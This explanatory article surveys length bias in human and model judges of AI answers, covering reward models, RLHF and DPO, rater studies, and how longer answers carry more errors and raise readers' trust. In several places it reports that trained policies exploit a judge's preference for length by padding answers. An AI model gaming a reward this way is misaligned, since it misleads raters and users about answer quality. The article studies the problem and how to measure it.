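# Length bias in human and model judgments of AI responses

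## How AI answers are compared, scored and used in training

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer more than its content deserves because it is longer. Researchers study this bias in people and AI models that compare answers written by language models. Developers use such comparisons to rank and train their models, so a bias toward long answers can lead the trained model to write longer ones.

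*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct answer of 24 words presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. A wrong answer of 31 words names quantum entanglement, a different phenomenon, and adds a closing remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. A reward model, which is trained to give answers numerical scores, gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.66. Without the closing remark, the wrong answer scored 4.47. The factual error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while seven words with almost no content raised it by 0.19. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is simple enough to follow through every stage of training.

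### From a choice to a score

The basic data is the preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. The judge is often a paid annotator. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used one dataset in which annotators chose between answers to open-ended questions and another that inferred the winner from upvotes on technical forums. A third had no judge, because a language model wrote the losing answers under instructions such as to be unhelpful.

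Any of these labels can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A rater who has forgotten the difference between superposition and entanglement will find both cat answers plausible and may well choose the fuller one.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

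P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In the cat example, the correct answer scores 4.48 and the other scores 4.66, a difference of −0.18, so the predicted chance that a judge picks the correct answer is 45.5%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change that chance, so a score of 4.66 means little on its own.

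A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. During training, it receives a penalty of −ln P for each preference pair, where P is the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. The penalty would be 0.79 if a rater had picked the correct cat answer and 0.61 if the rater had picked the wrong one. Training on each pair raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

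The formula does not include the judge's reasons for choosing an answer. People tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores would then put the longer answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is more than double the gap between the two cat answers.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change how a language model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the instruction-following model, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, and developers adjust it to make higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which established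 this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

Left unchecked, that last step would drive the policy toward whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore charge it for straying, and the policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

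This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, so the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(gap/β). Singhal and colleagues ran their training with a penalty coefficient β of 0.04, and a stricter variant with 0.12. If a policy at first writes the two cat answers equally often, a gap of 0.18 makes the long wrong answer about 4.5 times as likely as the short correct one under the stricter setting, and about 90 times as likely under the looser one. This calculation combines one group's scores with another group's settings, and a real training run only approaches the exact solution. Still, training on the scores of a nearly indifferent judge can evidently produce a policy that strongly favors one answer.

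*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the same chain for length and formatting, in which a mild imbalance in the preference data becomes a strong one in the reward model, and policies readily exploit it.

Research on length bias often involves three training algorithms. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and the answer's reward is compared with the reward predicted by a separate value network. PPO makes the words in the answer more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. To keep each update small, PPO stops adjusting a word's probability once it has moved past a set margin in the desired direction.

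Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO treats each as good or bad relative to the group's average score. The standard version also averages the update over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, so an answer's length directly affects the update.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes how to train a policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with an answer's score defined as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Any bias toward longer answers in the pairs therefore reaches the policy directly.

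RLHF is now one of several stages in training leading models, which go through many rounds. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing, and that much of it uses verifiable rewards, where a program can check the solution to a math problem or run the code. Programs can't check advice, explanation or tone this way, so developers still depend on somebody's judgment for those.

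### Model judges, win rates and leaderboards

Answers are often compared or graded by a language model in place of a person. This model is called an LLM judge, and according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now get their labels this way. The judge receives the prompt, two answers and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict for one answer or a tie. The instructions for MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, include the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", so its designers anticipated length bias.

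The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Each model's answers are compared with those of a preview version of GPT-4, which is also the judge. A win rate of 50% therefore means that GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as often as its own. Narrow and clear wins count equally, so a small bonus for length can change the win rate considerably if many comparisons are close.

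Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The formula is the same as for answers, but each score belongs to an AI model instead of a single answer. Leaving ties aside, a model that scores 0.18 higher than another should win 54.5% of their meetings. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the ranking changed. LMArena says users' preferences have already affected how companies train their models and which ones they release.

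### What counts as length bias

Longer answers may win because they are better, so their wins do not by themselves establish a bias. A test for bias has to vary length while holding content fixed. Natural answers rarely differ only in length, so researchers have to create answers that do.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias using grade-school math problems, whose solutions can be made longer and remain correct. For each problem, a language model produced a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. If it does so more often with the wordy version, it favors length; if less often, it penalizes length,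 as several recent reward models did. This standard allows a judge to consider length, as long as wordiness does not change which answer it judges to be right.

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, drawn from chat, coding, math and safety. *RM-Bench* has three versions of every right and every wrong answer: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Its "Hard" comparisons set a right answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. The short versions are summaries, so they lose content as well as length. In the chat portion, the right answers average 40 tokens in short form and 351 in detailed form. A judge could fairly prefer a detailed right answer to a summary of it, but preferring a detailed wrong answer to a correct summary is much harder to defend, so the Hard comparisons are better evidence of bias.

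Outside such experiments, "longer answers win" can describe three quite different situations.

The extra length may carry useful information. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may therefore be a legitimate thing to optimize for, and Hu and colleagues base their account on this idea. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. When they had GPT-4 write detailed, ordinary and concise answers, the judge chose detailed answers most often and concise ones least often. A judge who prefers the detailed answer in such a case need not be biased, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can strip out informative content. However, Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable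 the text is given the prompt, so surprising but irrelevant text also scores well.

The extra length may instead be padding that the judge rewards anyway, which is length bias in the strict sense. The crudest padding does not work, at least with GPT-4 as the judge. When Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4's answers three times, the win rate fell below 50%, and answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail also did badly. The more worrying padding is grammatical, on topic and true but adds almost nothing, like the closing remark in the cat answer.

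Even if length has no effect on the judge, longer answers may win more often because better models happen to write them. Suppose a judge checks only correctness. Model A writes 300-word answers and is right 80% of the time, while model B writes 150-word answers and is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, only A is right in 32% of comparisons, only B is right in 12%, and the rest are ties. The longer answer therefore wins 73% of the comparisons that aren't ties, even though the judge ignores length. This percentage is the length-heuristic accuracy, which measures how often the rule "pick the longer answer" matches the recorded choice. A value of 50% means no link between length and choice.

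Votes from this judge would look just like votes from one who prefers long answers. Statistical adjustment can separate the two only to the extent that the analyst has measured what else differs between the models. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) acknowledged this limit in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, where they adjusted Arena votes for the emotional tone of answers. They wrote that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with quality in ways they did not observe. Adjustments for length are open to the same doubt.

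## How strongly human raters favor longer answers

People who compare two AI answers choose the longer one somewhat more often than chance. In most public datasets they choose it about 52% to 61% of the time, and the rate depends a good deal on which models wrote the answers and who judged them.

### Length-heuristic accuracy in human data

Singhal and colleagues calculated length-heuristic accuracy for the three datasets they trained on. It was 55.7% for WebGPT, an OpenAI project's set of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers, and 59.6% for 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, labeled by upvotes. The second figure is a less reliable measure of preference because forum voters don't have to compare the two answers, or even read both.

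The highest of the three figures, 63.1%, is often cited with the other two, but it comes from RLCD, a dataset in which no human or model judged the answers. It measures how often a language model wrote a shorter answer when its prompt asked for a worse one.

Human raters' measured preference for longer answers looks small partly because raters often disagree with each other. Two WebGPT annotators agree on about 73% of pairs, and *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses this figure as an estimate of human performance. Always choosing the longer answer therefore covers about a quarter of the gap between chance (50%) and the agreement rate of a second annotator.

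Xu and colleagues also split the data by who had written the answers. On WebGPT, the longer answer won 57% of the time when models had written both, and 52% when a person had written one. On Hurdles, a set of comparisons from a 2021 study, the pattern was reversed, with the longer answer winning 48% of the time between two models and 61% between a model and a person. Raters preferred the human answer in 81% of those model-human pairs, so the 61% may reflect who wrote the longer answers more than their length.

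Comparing two texts from the same model rules out the possibility that raters choose longer texts only because better models write more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with summaries of Reddit posts. Their labelers still showed a mild preference for length, choosing the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

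| Comparisons | Who chose | Longer text won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, full dataset | Annotators | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| WebGPT, model against model | Annotators | 57% | Xu and colleagues |
| WebGPT, model against person | Annotators | 52% | Xu and colleagues |
| Hurdles, model against model | Annotators | 48% | Xu and colleagues |
| Hurdles, model against person | Annotators | 61% | Xu and colleagues |
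| Stack Exchange | Forum upvotes | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, same model | Trained labelers | 54–57% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Questions in seven fields | Subject experts | 68% | Xu and colleagues |

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conducted the widest survey, covering 14 popular preference datasets, and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The survey appears in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, the second version of the paper later titled *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. The paper attributes the difference to human labeling, but its appendix weakens that claim. GPT-4 supplied the chosen answers in one dataset, another pairs human experts' answers with ChatGPT's, and a reward model labeled a third dataset. Two of the 14 are versions of the same dataset, and at least one more merges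 existing ones. The survey is good evidence that training data lean toward long answers, but much weaker evidence that people do.

### Comparisons at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues worried about length, so they kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long and capped their models' summaries at 48 tokens. Their instructions to labelers listed conciseness fifth of six qualities, in rough order of importance. Within these limits, the models trained on human feedback learned to write longer summaries because labelers preferred them.

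To see how much of the models' success came from this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It has the form

log odds of choosing A over B = a(A) − a(B) + γ × ln(length of A / length of B)

where a is the strength of the model that wrote each summary and γ is the effect of length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and what remains is a prediction for summaries of the same length. On this estimate, labelers would still prefer the largest feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, a drop of about 5 percentage points. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. So most of the improvement survived the adjustment, though a third is a lot for texts that could differ by only a couple of dozen words.

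Length mattered more for news articles, whose summaries varied more in length. Labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the news site's own highlights 5.54, but the first three sentences were about 50% longer. A linear regression predicted that they would score 5.68 if they were as long as the highlights, which would erase four fifths of their lead.

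Stiennon and colleagues then checked whether the labelers had been careless. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the labeler had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. In 13 of these, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The researchers thought the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on chat answers, with 25 professionals and researchers from the tech industry as judges. GPT-4 answers written under an instruction to be concise beat GPT-4's ordinary answers only 10.8% of the time, but this rose to 29.6% when both answers came from the same 200-word length band. For answers from a prompt that demanded detail, relevance and logic, matching lengths lowered the win rate from 66.7% to 56.0%. Measured from an even 50%, matching removed about half of the concise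 answers' deficit and nearly two thirds of the elaborate answers' lead.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested what raters would give up for length, which none of these figures measure. They had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions that need no special expertise, such as how best to deal with stress. One answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major ones. The other two were factually correct, but one had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English and the other had the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and again at about 50.

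Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major errors were false facts and bad advice. One answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. GPT-4 sometimes left out the flaw it was told to include, so Wu and Aji reviewed every answer and edited those that needed it.

Pairing the 12 kinds of answer in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. A crowd of 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged them, about 14 each. All were in the United States and had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They could declare a tie, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty other raters, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji call these raters experts, but chose them for their education and command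 of English, not their knowledge of the questions' subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
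| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among crowd raters, cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered its score by 121 points, while adding major errors to the full-length answer lowered it by only 66. The long answer with major errors therefore scored 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons between them. Experts preferred the short correct answer, and the long one with major errors would win only about 31% of the time with them.

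Experts also penalized short answers. Halving a correct answer lowered its score by 133 points among experts, slightly more than among the crowd. But experts penalized major errors by 270 points, about four times as much as the crowd did. Wu and Aji also found that experts chose the longer text less often than the crowd or either of two AI judges.

The crowd's ratings are all fairly close to 1000, and the crowd and experts agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some workers probably clicked without reading much. Random clicking would pull all the ratings toward 1000, but it would not make a long wrong answer score higher than a short correct one. The expert ratings are less certain because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 expert comparisons.

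### Judges who know the subject

Xu and colleagues recruited 13 people with degrees in seven fields and had them compare answers to questions in their own field. Some pairs contained a popular Reddit answer and one from GPT-3, and others contained two Reddit answers. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained every choice in writing. They chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs (with a margin of error of about 8 points), the highest rate in the table of human data above.

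The experts' explanations of their choices suggest why. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of them with 50 from WebGPT's annotators, who were not specialists. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the WebGPT annotators 20 times. Completeness was the deciding reason 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the WebGPT annotators, who were far more likely to decide on conciseness. In a typical case, an expert preferred an explanation of baldness that covered hormones and the environment to one that gave a single theory.

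The experts, who spent a quarter of an hour on each question, favored longer answers more than the other group did, which suggests that the preference isn't mainly due to shallow reading. However, the two groups judged different questions, and the experts' choices may also reflect differences between human and model answers other than length. In history, where human answers averaged 356 words, the experts preferred them to GPT-3's about three quarters of the time.

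For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, then collected 1,530 comparisons from practicing attorneys. The attorneys picked the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That version was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the result can't separate a preference for quality from a preference for length, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But length alone can't explain the attorneys' choices, because they picked the shorter version about a third of the time.

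### When people want shorter answers

Unlike most of the raters discussed so far, participants in the PRISM dataset, which dates from late 2023, wrote their own prompts. They received replies from up to four models and scored each from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. Before the conversations, a survey had asked participants how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, but it had not asked about length. Yet among replies to the same prompt, features such as length were at least as strongly linked to the scores as the paper's text-based measures of the surveyed qualities.

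People differed in how much they rewarded length, and their comments gave some indication of this. Requests in the comments for longer or more detailed answers outnumbered requests for shorter ones by 24% to 7%. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Their general priorities in the survey did not predict how much weight they gave length. Such people are hard to identify from ratings alone because the median participant had only six conversations. Adding personal information to a model that predicted people's choices improved its accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

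The median PRISM reply had 57 words, and Wu and Aji's longer answers had about 100. Someone who prefers 100 words to 50 may well not prefer 1,000 to 500, so these results are weak evidence of how raters judge the much longer answers that current models can write.

In one part of the 2025 study *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 11 people put health questions to chatbots, one of which tended to write long answers. Participants were more likely to report scanning those answers for relevant information than reading them through. When asked about length, however, they tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Eleven people are too few to establish a general pattern, but readers who scan long answers and still value their length would be the most likely to miss padding.

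### Is preferring the longer answer a mistake?

Favoring longer answers may not be a bias, since longer answers often say more. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured whether models still included the facts critical to a user's decision when told that the user prefers short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical facts it included fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median fell from 530 words to 152 and the share from 96% to 89%. Most of the loss came from the shortening itself.

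A rater who can't check every fact might therefore sensibly treat length as a sign of completeness. But it can be a weak sign. In the same data, Flash-Lite's answers lost more than four fifths of their words but only about a fifth of their critical content. The right length also depends on the request. The annotator guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) define a verbose answer relative to what the prompt calls for, whether the extra words are repetition or "rich and insightful detail".

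Records of past choices can't settle the dispute, because raters who treat length differently can produce the same length-heuristic accuracy. For example, three different raters could all match WebGPT's figure by choosing the longer answer in about 55.7% of pairs. A rater with no length bias might always choose the better answer, with the longer answer being better in 55.7% of pairs. A rater who favors length might see pairs in which the longer answer is better half the time, but choose it regardless of quality in about one pair in nine and choose the better answer in the rest. A rater who penalizes length might see pairs in which the longer answer is better 65% of the time, but impatiently choose the shorter one regardless of quality in about one pair in seven and choose the better answer in the rest.

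Stiennon and colleagues' regression doesn't settle the question either, because it has no term for how much of the post a summary covers. If longer summaries cover more, some of the 5 points it removed reflected better coverage rather than a bias toward length.

An experimenter can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content by varying the two separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for AI judges with two kinds of pair, and the same logic applies to people. In the expansion pairs, the longer answer adds elaboration but no new facts, so a judge of quality should call a tie or slightly favor the original. In the truncation pairs, the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should choose it. A judge who only likes length picks the longer answer in both, so the expansion pairs expose the bias. The truncation pairs check that the judge notices missing content.

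This only works if the expansion adds no information, which also needs checking. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) had people compare original and edited image descriptions, and ran a separate experiment on how specific people found them.

Two experiments described above come close to this design with human raters. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then had other labelers choose between the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. They preferred the edited summary 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% when it was shorter. Evidently, people will choose a shorter text if it has been improved. The 12-point gap could be length bias, but additions may also improve a summary more than cuts do.

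In a second round, Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The experts rated the short correct answers 229 points lower than the long ones on helpfulness, which may well be reasonable when one answer has 50 words and the other has 100. But neither version contains a factual error, so the two should have tied on accuracy. The short version scored 93 points lower on accuracy with the crowd and 140 points lower with the experts. Some raters may have counted missing detail as inaccuracy, and the expert sample was small, but the simplest reading is that both groups judged the longer answers to be more accurate although they were only longer.

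## How many errors long answers contain and how many people catch

Wu and Aji's raters judged longer answers to be more accurate even when neither version contained a factual error. Longer answers also make more claims, so more of them can be wrong, and readers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

There is fairly good evidence that longer answers contain more errors, at least in factual writing. Direct evidence that people are less likely to catch a given error in a longer answer is weak. Experiments have found that people trust longer explanations more and overlook many errors in fluent, detailed answers. But none of the main experiments put the same error into a short answer and a longer one and counted how many readers found it.

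### A worked example

A longer answer can contain more errors even if each of its claims is just as reliable. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵), and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). The average number of errors rises from 0.25 to 1.

A hurried reader who has time to check three claims, and judges all three correctly, would check 60% of the short answer but only 15% of the long one. A patient reader would check 60% of both, which means 12 claims in the long answer.

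| | 5 claims, 3 checked | 20 claims, 12 checked | 20 claims, 3 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Errors caught | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Errors missed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 10% | 34% | 58% |

The patient reader misses 0.40 errors in the long answer, up from 0.10 in the short one, only because the long answer makes more claims. The hurried reader misses 0.85 because they also catch a smaller share of the errors.

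The hurried reader also catches 0.15 errors per answer at both lengths. The two answers look equally reliable to this reader, though the long one contains four times as many errors. A rater like this would have no reason to mark the long answer down and might well prefer it for its detail.

In real answers, errors vary in importance, and a sensible reader checks the doubtful claims first. More text can also help a reader catch errors, because a false claim may contradict something else in the answer. Some padding makes no claims, so the closing remark in the cat answer, for example, would add few if any errors, though it would still take some of the reader's time.

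### Error rates in longer answers

The example assumes that the error rate per claim stays the same as answers get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this with GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500.

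The automatic checker split each answer into individual facts and had a language model compare each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support the fact, the checker ran a Google search and compared the fact with the results. Any fact still unsupported counted as an error.

In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. For the biographies, this means the error rate rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it contains eight to nine times as many errors. Most of that increase comes from the extra facts and the rest from the higher error rate.

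Some of the measured decline could come from the checker's mistakes. The checker disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 11% of 786 facts, which is higher than the error rate it found at any of these lengths. Its mistakes may be more common in long answers, because long biographies probably include more obscure facts, and the checker may be more likely to miss the support for a true fact if it is obscure.

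Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline, and tested each on the biographies.

The first was that errors lead to more errors. An unsupported fact made it slightly more likely that the next fact would be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but the link disappeared beyond the next fact. The researchers also falsified the opening sentences of biographies and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97% to 83%, as intended, but precision in the rest of the text stayed at about 91% with or without the false opening.

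The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o becomes less accurate when it has a lot of its own text to take into account. They had it write about a person's early or personal life and then add 200 words about their career. The career part stayed about 92.5% accurate when the first part grew from 100 or 150 words to 400 or more.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well and fills the space with less certain ones. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Across three pairings of topics, covering two parts instead of one raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of well-learned facts is the main cause, though the evidence is indirect because they could not see which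 facts GPT-4o had learned.

On this account, errors come from asking for more than the model has learned, so a long answer on a familiar subject may be quite accurate. This could also help explain why earlier findings conflict. According to Zhao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2024) saw precision decline over longer outputs, while Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations (invented facts). But Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, and only on writing that consists almost entirely of checkable facts.

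A study of programming answers is consistent with this account. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and called 77% verbose, meaning they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, while the accepted human answers averaged 214.

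Yet the wordier groups of answers contained errors less often. Answers to the most viewed questions were verbose 84% of the time and wrong 45% of the time, compared with 72% and 58% for the least viewed questions. Answers to questions from before ChatGPT's release were also wordier and more often correct than answers to newer ones. Kabir and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training data included more about the popular and older topics, which would make its answers both longer and more likely to be right. The data come from 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about current models.

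Length and error can also go together because a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length, and that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do. One explanation it offers is that early errors lead to further mistakes and more words. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of early errors leading to later ones in GPT-4o's biographies, but the two studies used different models and tasks. If the pattern is common, unusual length can sometimes be a warning that an answer is wrong.

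### Confidence in longer explanations

People seem to do the opposite. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 301 participants in total. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

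The researchers deliberately mixed questions on which the models had high confidence with questions on which they had low confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, and participants had many wrong answers to catch.

The researchers used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a participant gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

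In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the probabilities contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations mostly did not convey it.

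The second experiment varied the length of the explanations for the other 179 participants. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The researchers also varied this statement ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and balanced all nine combinations of length and certainty across the questions, so neither length nor stated certainty indicated whether an answer was correct.

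Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short ones than in those with none. The Bayes factors were 25 and over 100, so the data for each comparison were at least 25 times as likely if confidence differed as if it did not.

Long explanations of about a hundred words made participants more confident than nine-word answers with no explanation, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that the two do not differ.

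Steyvers and colleagues think participants processed the explanations shallowly and relied on cues such as length. Participants could apparently use a cue when it was informative, though. When the researchers kept only the responses whose stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations.

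This is good evidence that longer explanations raise confidence, but much weaker evidence about missed errors, because participants were poor at spotting wrong answers at every length. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know so little about a subject will miss most errors however short the answer is, so their AUC could not fall much.

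The longer explanations also gave more reasons, so they were not just padded versions of the shorter ones. Each explanation supported a single answer that was right or wrong as a whole. Spotting a false sentence in a long, mostly correct answer is a different task for a reader. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions.

### Accepting and rejecting wrong answers

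Higher confidence matters most if it changes which answers people accept. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. The researchers chose 12 yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants answered each question after seeing a response of at most 180 words from a fictional AI model, either a bare answer or an answer with an explanation.

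When the model was wrong and gave no sources, participants agreed with its answer 78.2% of the time without an explanation and 82.8% of the time with one. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%.

Explanations therefore made people more willing to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. If the model were right half the time, participants would have answered about 48% of questions correctly with explanations and 45% without them, a small overall gain even though they accepted more of the model's errors.

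Participants rejected 31.8% of wrong answers when they saw clickable sources without an explanation, compared with 21.8% when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered this to 23.1%. This may be because readers who have a satisfying explanation see less need to check. Participants did click on sources less often when there was an explanation, but the difference was small (25.0% against 28.2%), and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

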